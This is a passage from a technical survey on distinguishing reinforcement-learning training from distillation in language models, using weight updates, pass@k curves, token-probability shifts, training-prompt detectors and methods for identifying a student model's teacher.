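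Plain distillation from a same-base teacher is less likely to reproduce the RL update. At the start of training, the average gradient over an unlimited supply of teacher text would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}[\nabla \log \pi_B(y)] = \sum_y \big(\pi_T(y) - \pi_B(y)\big) \nabla \log \pi_B(y),$$

because a model's average gradient on its own text is zero. Only the differences between teacher and base would then matter. But a real dataset is finite, and the student also learns the accidents of the particular texts it contains. In the DeepScaleR comparison, SFT used one answer to each of about 17,000 problems and produced an update 11 times as large as the RL one. If that update consisted of the whole RL update plus unrelated changes at right angles to it, the cosine between the two would still be only about 0.09. DeepSeek's Dev3 checkpoint, which learned from the written traces of an RL model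 with the same base, probably falls into this category.

### Stages in sequence

An RL stage that follows distillation is hard to detect in the combined weight update. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* reports the size of both updates in one such case. Distillation moved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 11.9% of its weight norm to produce R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and RL then moved that model by 0.07% to produce DeepScaleR. If the two updates are orthogonal, RL accounts for about 0.004% of the combined update's squared norm, and the combined update has a cosine similarity of 0.99998 with the distillation update alone. The RL update can be distinguished only because DeepSeek published the intermediate checkpoint.

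Reversing the order doesn't make the RL easier to detect, because the total weight change is the sum of the two updates either way. A long distillation run after RL would hide the RL just as thoroughly, and subtracting the base model's weights would not show which came first.

Retraining the original checkpoint on an RL model's traces, as DeepSeek did for R1, discards the RL weights. Cetin and colleagues describe developers repeating this in cycles, with a new round of RL after each retraining. The final weights then include RL updates only from the last cycle, and earlier RL affects them only through the text the model imitated. Cetin and colleagues' own method trains only the teacher with RL. The teacher sees both the problem and its solution and learns to write explanations, which are rewarded according to how well a small student model predicts the solution after reading them. The models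 trained on these explanations need only SFT, although the reward depended on what a student could understand.

When a model is trained with RL and on-policy distillation in sequence, neither update obscures the other because they are similar in size. However, it is hard to tell how much each method contributed to the small, sparse total update. For example, *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* lists the post-SFT training of MiniCPM5-1B, a public model, as RL and on-policy distillation. The total change is 0.069% of the weight norm, and 81.7% of the weights are unchanged. Either method could have produced those figures on its own.

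Later RL can also make different kinds of distillation harder to tell apart by behaviour. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers, and those that learned from their own text did better on puzzles with four. After 300 steps of RL on four-number puzzles, that advantage was no longer reliable. The best final results came from students that had learned from the teacher's text, some of which got almost no answers right at the start of RL.

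## How reinforcement learning and distillation change the range of answers

An investigator who can't see a model's weights can still ask it the same question hundreds of times. How much the answers vary depends partly on how the model was trained. Direct RL reinforces solutions the model already finds, so it could leave the model with fewer ways to solve a problem. Distillation could add new methods from the teacher.

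### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large $k$ gives more weight to problems the model solves only occasionally.

Suppose a base model solves two problems with probabilities 0.3 and 0.05. After RL, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

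| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.981 | 0.500 |

The RL model is far more accurate on a single attempt, but the base model does better with five attempts because it can still solve the second problem.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. The standard estimate is

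$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With two correct answers out of ten and $k = 3$, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain none, so the estimate is 0.533. The simpler formula with $p = 0.2$ gives 0.488, and its estimates are too low on average. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, so a pass@k curve is noisiest at its far end.

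### Reinforcement learning and the base model's range

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared public RL models with their starting checkpoints on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with few attempts per problem, but the starting models caught up and passed them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all among those 23.

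A model can also reach a correct answer by luck, especially over many attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read each model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. The base model gave at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO and tested it during training. The first two columns of scores are for competition problems held out from the training set.

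| RL steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The loss of range is much smaller than the gain in accuracy, and it appears only when many answers are sampled. On MATH-500, models trained with six different RL algorithms were all still slightly ahead of the base model at $k = 256$, so an investigator who stopped there could miss the crossing, if there is one. When an RL model's sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the token choices are) was raised until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, the gap in range narrowed only a little.

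Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the base model could already produce all of the RL model's reasoning. Part of their evidence is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each token of a text. On two AIME problems, the RL model's answers were about as predictable under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers.

But an answer can have a low perplexity even if it contains a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose the base model gives 990 tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 100% and the other ten a probability of 1% each. The perplexity is only 1.05, close to the minimum of 1, but the base model would write that answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts on average. The pass@k results are better evidence because they show the base model solving the problems, though not necessarily in the same way.

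Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found some evidence against the stronger claim. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct answers from its RL-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, almost matching the RL model's 74.8%. So the RL model's answers were more useful for training than a sample of the base model's correct ones. The RL model's answers weren't longer than the base model's, and they contained fewer words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so an investigator can't rely on those words as a sign of RL.

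### When distillation adds range

Yue and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every $k$ they tried. This suggests a simple test in which a curve that crosses below the base model's indicates RL and one that stays above it indicates distillation.

Kim and colleagues show that distillation can produce the first pattern too. They collected 256 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of 7,500 training problems and discarded the problems it never solved. They then fine-tuned it on up to four correct solutions to each remaining problem, written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but at large $k$ the student's curve crossed below the base model's, as in RL. The curve for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained from the same base model, stayed above the base model's. At $k = 256$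 on AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 21 problems (70.0%) and the base model solved 17 (56.7%).

Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of answers only when the teacher's text contains new knowledge, and that copying a reasoning style isn't enough. The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of knowledge, because DeepSeek's student was also trained on far more text, from a different teacher, and presumably on harder problems. But it does show that a distilled model can have the curve we would expect from RL.

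They also report that both RL and their own distillation made the model worse at difficult problems. Of 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, seven had no correct answer after their distillation and three had none after RL. Some of this is chance, because a problem with a true success rate of one in 256 would have no correct answers in 37% of repeat tests even if the model were unchanged.

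*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by using the same questions for both methods. The main teacher was an RL-trained Qwen2.5-14B, and the questions weren't limited to those the student could already solve. RL usually gave higher accuracy, while distillation gave higher pass@k at large $k$. The paper attributes this to distillation strongly pushing the student towards text it had assigned low probability, which spreads the student's probability over more answers.

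Pass@k requires only outputs and a way to mark them, so an investigator can measure it through a paid interface. Without the starting checkpoint, though, the investigator can't tell whether training widened or narrowed the range of answers. A curve that starts high and barely rises as k grows could come from RL, fine-tuning on a narrow set of solutions, a low sampling temperature or an easy benchmark. With the starting checkpoint, a curve that stays above the base model's is moderate evidence that the model was trained on outside text. If the two curves cross, the investigator learns only that training narrowed the range.

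### Distinct solution paths

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model finds one solution or 20 different ones. To count the different solutions, *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers per problem from public models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. It grouped answers with similar wording and counted the groups of correct and incorrect answers separately.

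RL reduced the number of distinct solutions, both correct and incorrect, whether it started from a base model or a distilled one. Distillation added distinct correct solutions but left most of the incorrect ones. RL improves accuracy by removing incorrect solutions but also loses some correct ones, which fits the pass@k results.

Matsutani and colleagues then split the answers into sentences, sorted these into 2,000 groups by meaning, and ranked the groups by how often a model used them. Frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. RL made the decline about 2.5 times steeper, while distillation made it about a third as steep. For example, if frequency fell tenfold over 500 ranks in a base model, it would fall tenfold over about 200 ranks after RL and 1,500 after distillation.

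The distilled models came from DeepSeek and the RL models from other groups, so the training data differed. The step counts may also partly reflect length, because a longer answer has room for more kinds of step. However, the same pattern appeared in a further test after SFT on a smaller dataset with one trace per problem, so the pattern doesn't depend on having several teacher solutions per problem.

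An investigator can compute these counts from outputs alone, but there is no standard value for an untrained model. The counts depend on the problems, the temperature and the similarity threshold, so they are useful mainly for comparing a model with its starting checkpoint under the same conditions.

### Longer training runs

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually take a model beyond its base. The developers of ProRL argue that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model with a curriculum, a chosen order of training problems that typically runs from easier to harder.

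One mechanism could plausibly explain both. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers will almost never contain a success, so the model will learn almost nothing from the problem under GRPO. But if practice on easier problems raises that rate to one in 100, about 15% of groups will contain a success, and training on the problem itself can then raise the rate further. The base model would almost always fail this problem at $k = 256$, so the RL model would seem to have gained a new ability. Whether the ability counts as new depends on how many attempts we allow the base model.

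ProRL isn't a clean test of direct RL, because it started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Matsutani and colleagues used ProRL's trained model as their 1.5-billion-parameter case of RL after distillation, and found that it wrote fewer distinct correct solutions to competition mathematics problems than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did. These findings are compatible, since a model could solve more problems while producing fewer different solutions to each one. But if long RL runs can widen the range of problems a model can solve, a pass@k curve above the base model's is weaker evidence of distillation.

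### One starting checkpoint, two methods

Most of these comparisons use models that different groups trained on different data. To avoid this problem, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, the UniReason models, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with 140 steps of GRPO, using correct answers as the reward. They trained the other two with SFT on correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, which wrote one set with its long thinking mode on and the other with it off.

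The paper averages scores over four benchmarks in each category. "Other reasoning" covers science, code, planning and medicine, while "non-reasoning" covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage. The shift measures how far the model's activations moved from the base model's.

| | Base model | RL | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
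| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| Activation shift, mathematics | – | 8.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Activation shift, non-reasoning | – | 36.9 | 38.2 | 113.7 |

(Two of the averages printed for other reasoning don't match the individual scores, so the table gives recalculated ones.)

RL and SFT with thinking on scored similarly in mathematics, but SFT lost more than half of the base model's score on non-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues take this as evidence that RL preserves general abilities and SFT damages them.

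Some of the damage may come from the format of the answers. The thinking model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether a statement is accurate, while guessing would score around 50%. A model that had only forgotten facts would do better than 2.3%, so this one probably often failed to answer in the form the marking software expected. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ versus $1 \times 10^{-6}$), which could explain some of the forgetting and part of the gap in the weight counts for the same models.

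Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 public models. They divided each model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics, so a negative result means the model got worse on those other tasks. On non-reasoning tasks, most SFT models had negative results and most RL models had positive ones. But DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model, scored −6.8, and LIMO-32B, an SFT model, scored −6.7. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored higher than both, at −3.1.

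The activation shifts of SFT and RL models overlap too. The activations of S1.1-32B, an SFT model, shifted by 2.4 on mathematics and 7.5 on non-reasoning tasks. Those of the RL version of General-Reasoner, a 14-billion-parameter model, shifted by 2.9 and 64.8. Measuring these shifts requires the weights of both the starting checkpoint and the trained model. Weak performance outside mathematics is easy to observe without the starting checkpoint, but narrow training data, a high learning rate or an unusual answer format could also cause it.

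### Where token probabilities change

The UniReason models also differ in which tokens they choose. Huan and colleagues had each trained model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token at the same point in the text. The rank shift is zero when both models rank a token equally. The average shift was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for SFT with thinking off. In one mathematics example, the base model ranked 15 tokens differently from the RL model and 390 differently from an SFT model. Those totals exaggerate the contrast if the SFT model's answer was longer, but the averages don't.

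Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team studied the same question in more detail in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They took answers written by RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the RL model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO and more than 98% for one from SimpleRL-Zoo. An SFT model from the same base had large differences at many more positions.

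The few changed positions matter a lot. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices as it wrote an answer recovered the gains from RL. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's answers removed those gains. The differences were largest near the start of an answer, where the model often chooses its approach. A small change there affects everything that follows, which helps explain how RL can remove whole solutions while leaving most of the text looking familiar.

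Token-level changes are probably the best output-based sign of direct RL in this section, but measuring them requires the starting checkpoint and access to its token probabilities. The changes also depend on the training settings. DAPO lets a single step raise a token's probability further than standard clipping does, and stricter clipping left more positions unchanged. A short SFT run, SFT on the model's own answers, or on-policy distillation might also change only a few positions. Widespread changes are therefore evidence against training by direct RL alone, while sparse changes are evidence only that training stayed close to what the model already did.

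### Detecting the prompts used in reinforcement learning

RL seems to narrow a model's answers most on the problems it trained on. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and counted three-word phrases that appeared in at least half of its answers to a problem. Between steps 50 and 200, the number of these phrases containing mathematical reasoning rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on new ones. The model usually settled on a few solution structures for each problem rather than a single memorised answer.

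Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, uses this difference to test whether a prompt was part of RL training.

1. It samples 32 answers to the prompt.
2. For every pair of answers, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the longer answer.
3. For each answer, it keeps the distance to the most similar other answer.
4. It averages the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the model trained on the prompt.

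Zhang and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen training prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-32B | RL | 0.76 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 0.75 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 0.72 |
| JustRL | Distillation, then RL | 0.66 |
| Four 7B models trained for the test | RL on logic problems | 0.57 to 0.80 |
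| ProRL | Distillation, then RL | 0.80 (mathematics), 0.69 (code) |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Distillation | 0.76 |

The detector averaged 0.70 over the first eight models, compared with 0.60 for the best alternative. This is too weak to judge a single prompt, but testing hundreds of prompts could show that a whole dataset was used in training. The new problems for the public RL models came mostly from difficult competitions. Harder problems may produce more varied answers anyway, which would make the detector look better than it is. The four models trained for the test mostly avoid this bias, and the detector averaged 0.68 on them.

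The detector needs only the model's outputs and a list of candidate prompts, not the starting checkpoint. OpenR1-Distill-7B, from Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, is the only model in the table trained with distillation alone. The detector picked out its distillation prompts as well as it picked out the RL prompts of any public RL-only model. The detector can therefore suggest that a developer trained on a prompt, but it can't show whether the developer used RL.

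Zhang and colleagues think the student partly inherited its RL teacher's narrow range of answers. The student may instead have memorised the teacher's traces, which would also make its answers to the training prompts more alike. A simple perplexity test scored 0.70 on this student and averaged 0.60 on the RL models, as we might expect if the student had memorised the traces. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a student whose teacher had no RL, or one trained on human solutions. Either test would help separate the two explanations.

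In principle, a student can inherit its teacher's narrow range of answers. The distillation objective is optimized when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does, so if the teacher nearly always uses one method, a student that matches it perfectly will too. But a teacher that is narrow compared with its own base model may still produce more distinct solutions than a much smaller student could before distillation. R1's students gained distinct correct solutions even though R1 had been trained with RL.

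The clearest test would use a teacher and student with the same base model. Kim and colleagues trained such a student by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on answers from its RL version. The student nearly matched the teacher's accuracy, but they give no pass@k curve for it. If the student's curve crossed the base model's at the same point as the teacher's, pass@k would not help distinguish an RL model from a distilled copy of it.

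## Recognising a teacher in a student's outputs

The tests so far check for general effects of imitation, such as a large weight update or new ways of solving a problem. An investigator can also look for signs of a specific teacher. If a model shares DeepSeek-R1's habits and its starting checkpoint doesn't, it probably learned from R1's text or from text very like it. Finding no teacher is only slight evidence of direct RL, because a search can easily miss a teacher that isn't on the investigator's list or whose reasoning is hidden.

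### Comparison with a reference checkpoint

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that you can't reliably identify a student's teacher by picking the candidate whose text has the highest probability under the student. They trained 19 small students on text from three known teachers, then used this method to look for each student's teacher among four candidates. It gave the right answer for two of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and for none of the other twelve, while guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

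Some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues correct for this with a reference model, an earlier relative of the student that ideally was not trained on the teacher's text. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reference is its starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the starting checkpoint isn't available, an older model from the same family may work.

1. The investigator chooses about 200 public prompts, which need not be the ones used in the distillation.
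2. Every candidate teacher answers every prompt, and the investigator keeps the first 2,048 tokens of each answer.
3. The investigator computes the average log-probability per token of each answer under the student and under the reference, and subtracts one from the other.
4. The candidate with the highest average difference is the likeliest teacher.

For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the score in step 3 is

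$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log \pi_S(y \mid x) - \log \pi_R(y \mid x)\Big],$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_R$ the reference. Suppose the student gives candidate A's text an average log-probability of −0.50 and candidate B's text −0.40. Raw likelihood favours B. But if the reference gave them −0.80 and −0.45, training improved the prediction of A's text by 0.30 and of B's by only 0.05, which points to A.

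With this correction, the test picked the right teacher for all 19 students. Rawat and colleagues could also identify the teacher of a 1.5-billion-parameter student from a checkpoint saved after only 32 training examples.

They then tried seven public models whose training data and settings they didn't control. Six were DeepSeek's distilled models, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, which another group had trained on R1's traces. With ten candidate teachers, including R1, o1, o3 and three Claude models, guessing would be right 10% of the time. The test identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models on both prompt sets. They also sorted each candidate's scores and compared the candidates rank by rank, and R1 came top in 97.2% of the comparisons.

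When the test used only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, it picked R1 for none of the seven students, and R1 came top in 0.5% of the comparisons. That is far worse than guessing, so hiding the reasoning made the test favour the wrong candidates, probably because these students had mostly learned to write long reasoning. R1's full responses averaged 5,086 words on one prompt set and its final answers only 284, so the other candidates' reasoning probably resembled the students' training text more than R1's short answers did. OpenAI's interface gives only a summary of o1's reasoning, so a low score for o1 is poor evidence that a model didn't learn from it.

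The test's accuracy also depends on the reference model. For a Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct student distilled from GPT-OSS-120B, the test was always right with an instruction-tuned Llama as the reference and always wrong with a base Llama. Unusual instructions to the teacher can also make its style harder to recognise. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the training text under a highly customised prompt, the test identified it as the teacher for only two of four students.

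### The candidate list and the threshold

The four steps always produce a name, even if none of the candidates taught the model. To decide whether any of them did, Rawat and colleagues measure the gap between the two highest average scores. They report distillation only if the gap is significantly above a threshold on both prompt sets and the same candidate leads on both. This assumes that at most one candidate was a teacher. If two teachers contributed equally, their scores might be similar, and the small gap would make it look as if no candidate had taught the model.

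A good threshold is hard to set in advance. The one that worked best on the 19 controlled students classified 85.5% of those cases correctly, but only 53.6% of the cases built from the seven public models, half of which had R1 on the list of candidate teachers. When the threshold for each public model was set using the other six, the method detected R1 in six of the seven. With R1 taken off the list, it did not wrongly identify any other candidate as the teacher. An investigator facing an unknown teacher would not have six other students of the same teacher to calibrate with.

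In the controlled students, which lacked that help, the test detected 13 of the 19 teachers, including all 12 from the two reasoning models but only one of the seven from Llama, which writes no long reasoning. With the true teacher removed from the list and the threshold set without any of its students, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in five of the 19 cases.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a result should change an investigator's view. Suppose the investigator considers direct RL and distillation equally likely, and a distilled model's teacher has an even chance of being on the list. At a detection rate of 13 in 19, the test would find a distilled model's teacher about 34% of the time. A failed search would then raise the probability of direct RL from 50% to only about 60%, even if the test never gave a false alarm on an RL model. A successful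 search would raise the probability of distillation to 87% if the false-alarm rate were 5%, but to only 57% if it were five in 19.

The test's false-alarm rate on models trained by direct RL is unknown, because the negative cases were all distilled students whose teacher was missing from the list. If a direct-RL model had learned to write long reasoning on its own, every candidate's reasoning would be more likely under it than under its base model, and one candidate might gain enough to pass the threshold. Running the test on direct-RL models with no known teacher, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, would measure the false-alarm rate.

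### Grammatical habits

An investigator who can't get token probabilities can compare the models' writing instead. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but that students copied their teachers' preferred sequences of parts of speech, such as noun, verb and adjective.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) built on this with a method called SCOUT, which replaces each word with its part of speech and counts the sequences of three to five tags. Many of the resulting patterns come from stock phrases, such as "I hope it is correct", which Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote in 140 of 200 mathematics answers. SCOUT averages the counts for each candidate teacher into a profile, drops the 15% of patterns that distinguish the candidates least,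 and measures the distance $\delta_i(S,T)$ between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and candidate $T$'s profile.

Some candidates write in a generic way and so look close to everyone. SCOUT corrects for this by comparing the student's distance with those of the other candidates:

$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T)} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\delta_i(S,T) - \mu_i(T)\big].$$

Here $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance from the other candidates' answers to $T$'s profile on that prompt, $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the most likely teacher. The correction serves the same purpose as Rawat and colleagues' reference model, but it doesn't need an earlier checkpoint.

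SCOUT detected the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the true teacher was missing from the candidates, it accepted none of them. A student's outputs can also show the influence of more than one teacher. Dream-7B, a language model that refines its text in several passes instead of writing from left to right, learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its writing became measurably more similar to that of both.

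### Training questions, sentences and student weights

Several other tests can look like teacher identification but support different conclusions.

| Test | What the investigator needs | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-based identification | Token probabilities from the student and a reference, and text from the candidates | One candidate is the likeliest source of the training text |
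| Token probability deviation | The student's probabilities for its own answers, and a list of questions | The model trained on a particular question |
| Sentence tracing | Token probabilities from the student, its starting checkpoint and a known teacher | A particular sentence fits the teacher better than the starting checkpoint |
| Weights and interface | The student's weights, and outputs from the candidates | One candidate is the likeliest teacher (tested on image models only) |

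Token probability deviation comes from Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*. A distilled model tends to be more confident when it answers a question from its training data. The investigator has the model answer a question by always choosing the likeliest token, and then computes

$$\text{TPD} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{300} \max(0,\, \tau - p_i)^{\alpha},$$

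where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token, $\tau$ is a high reference probability, $E$ is the number of tokens that fall below $\tau$, and $\alpha$ adjusts how much small shortfalls count. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, an answer with two tokens below the line, at 0.8 and 0.4, scores 0.3. An answer with only one, at 0.8, scores 0.1, and the lower score suggests that the model trained on the question.

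Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on S1, a set of questions with reasoning traces, and held some questions back. The test had an AUC of 0.918, where guessing would score 0.5. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 47% of the training questions. That is accurate enough to judge a whole dataset but not always a single question. If only 1 in 100 of the questions an investigator tried had been in training, about two-thirds of the flagged questions would be false alarms.

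A low score doesn't show who wrote the answer to the question in the training data, or even that the data contained one. A model trained on the question with RL could also become more confident about it, just as the detector for RL prompts described earlier picked out distillation prompts too.

Sentence tracing requires a known teacher. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave distilled models new questions and computed the probability of each sentence in the answers under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. They define a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They call a sentence "shared" if all three probabilities are close, a "teacher" sentence if the teacher's probability is well above the original student's, and a "student" sentence if it is well below. The remaining sentences are "boosted",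 with similar probabilities under the teacher and original student but a different, usually higher, probability under the distilled model.

The analysis covered three students: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a later DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, and LIMO-v2, which had several teachers. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the model often restates the problem and makes a plan. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences on average, so the students carried their teachers' patterns into questions they hadn't trained on. In LIMO-v2, correct answers had more teacher sentences early on and more boosted sentences later. In the other two models, which are smaller, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers.

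Boosted sentences can't distinguish distillation from RL, because RL also makes existing text more likely. Even a teacher sentence is weaker evidence than its name suggests, since the label requires only that the supposed teacher assign the sentence a much higher probability than the original student does. If a model developed a habit through RL that R1 also has, such as checking its work, the method might label the resulting sentences as teacher sentences even though the model wasn't trained on R1's outputs. Tracing an RL-trained model from the same base against the same supposed teacher would show how often this happens.

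In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the student's weights to choose the test inputs. For image classifiers, they train a generator to make pictures that the student classifies with confidence. They show these pictures to the student and every candidate teacher, then pick the candidate whose output probabilities are closest to the student's. With 100 pictures, this identified the correct teacher for 87% of students on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, where guessing among four candidates would give 25%. On ImageNet, with three candidates, it was right for 75%. Given 50 or more test images, a version for text-to-image models identified the teachers of all ten public students.

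They did not test language models, and their method wouldn't apply to them directly. The generator relies partly on training-image statistics that many image classifiers store in their weights, and language models store no equivalent. Most of the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities or internal features, which reveal more about the teacher than sampled text does. The test became unreliable when the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight in the training objective.

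### Planted marks

A teacher's owner can make the teacher easier to identify by watermarking its outputs. The watermark slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret key, and a student trained on enough marked text may pick up the same preferences. *Watermark Basins* (2026) proposes a way to detect such students from their outputs. In its experiments, 100 copies of Qwen2.5-3B trained on marked traces did about as well in mathematics, on average, as a copy trained on unmarked traces, so a developer who copied the traces would have little reason to notice the mark.

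A watermark can identify a teacher only if the teacher's owner added it before the copying. Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can often weaken or remove watermarks. More generally, Javaheri and colleagues found that later RL can weaken protections against distillation.

### Unlisted teachers and fellow students

DeepSeek's models show that a test can pick the wrong teacher when the true one isn't among the candidates. The six distilled students learned their reasoning from an unreleased checkpoint, which wasn't on Rawat and colleagues' list. The released R1 was on the list, but it trained on the same dataset as the students, so it is closer to a fellow student than to their teacher. The test picked R1 anyway, presumably because its outputs closely resemble those of the unreleased checkpoint.

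This is reassuring for testing whether a model learned from DeepSeek's reasoning traces, but it is a problem for working out who copied whom. If two companies trained models on text from the same hidden teacher, each might look like the other's source. Jang and colleagues found that adding close relatives of the teacher to the list of candidates sharply reduced how often they could identify the exact teacher. Release dates can rule out some directions of copying, but not a shared teacher.

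A developer's internal model is the hardest teacher to find. If a company trains a model by RL, never releases it, and distils it into a public one, outsiders have no text from the teacher and can't include it among the candidate teachers. Their search would probably find either no match or a model related to the teacher.

Students with different base models are an easier case. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three sets of small additions to one language model, one each for the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. They then checked which version best predicted each text from a suspect model. Two students of GPT, based on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both matched GPT most often. For all six students with known teachers, the most frequent match was the correct family, which accounted for between 63.3% and 93.6% of the texts.

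### Web text and self-identification

Ko and colleagues also tested models with no reported teacher. They matched 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. These shares are as high as the known students', but they are weaker evidence of distillation. The method only measures resemblance to three families, and a model can also pick up their style from the many AI-written pages on the web.

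As a partial check, Ko and colleagues count the texts that none of the three versions predicts better than the original language model. These made up at most 0.4% of texts for the seven main deployed models they tested, but 68.2% for Falcon3-7B-Instruct and 74.6% for Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, neither of which is reported to have been distilled from these families. However, both are small models from an earlier generation and may have been trained on less AI-written text of any kind, so the difference doesn't show that the newer models had a deliberate distillation stage.

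A reference checkpoint can remove the effect of web text only if it shares the student's pretraining. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its reference were pretrained on the same web pages, so subtracting one score from the other mostly cancels what they learned there. When Rawat and colleagues tested R1 itself, they used DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the reference, an older relative that doesn't share R1's pretraining. In that test, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. But R1 started from V3-Base, whose web data contained OpenAI-written answers, and those could produce the same result without any distillation from o1.

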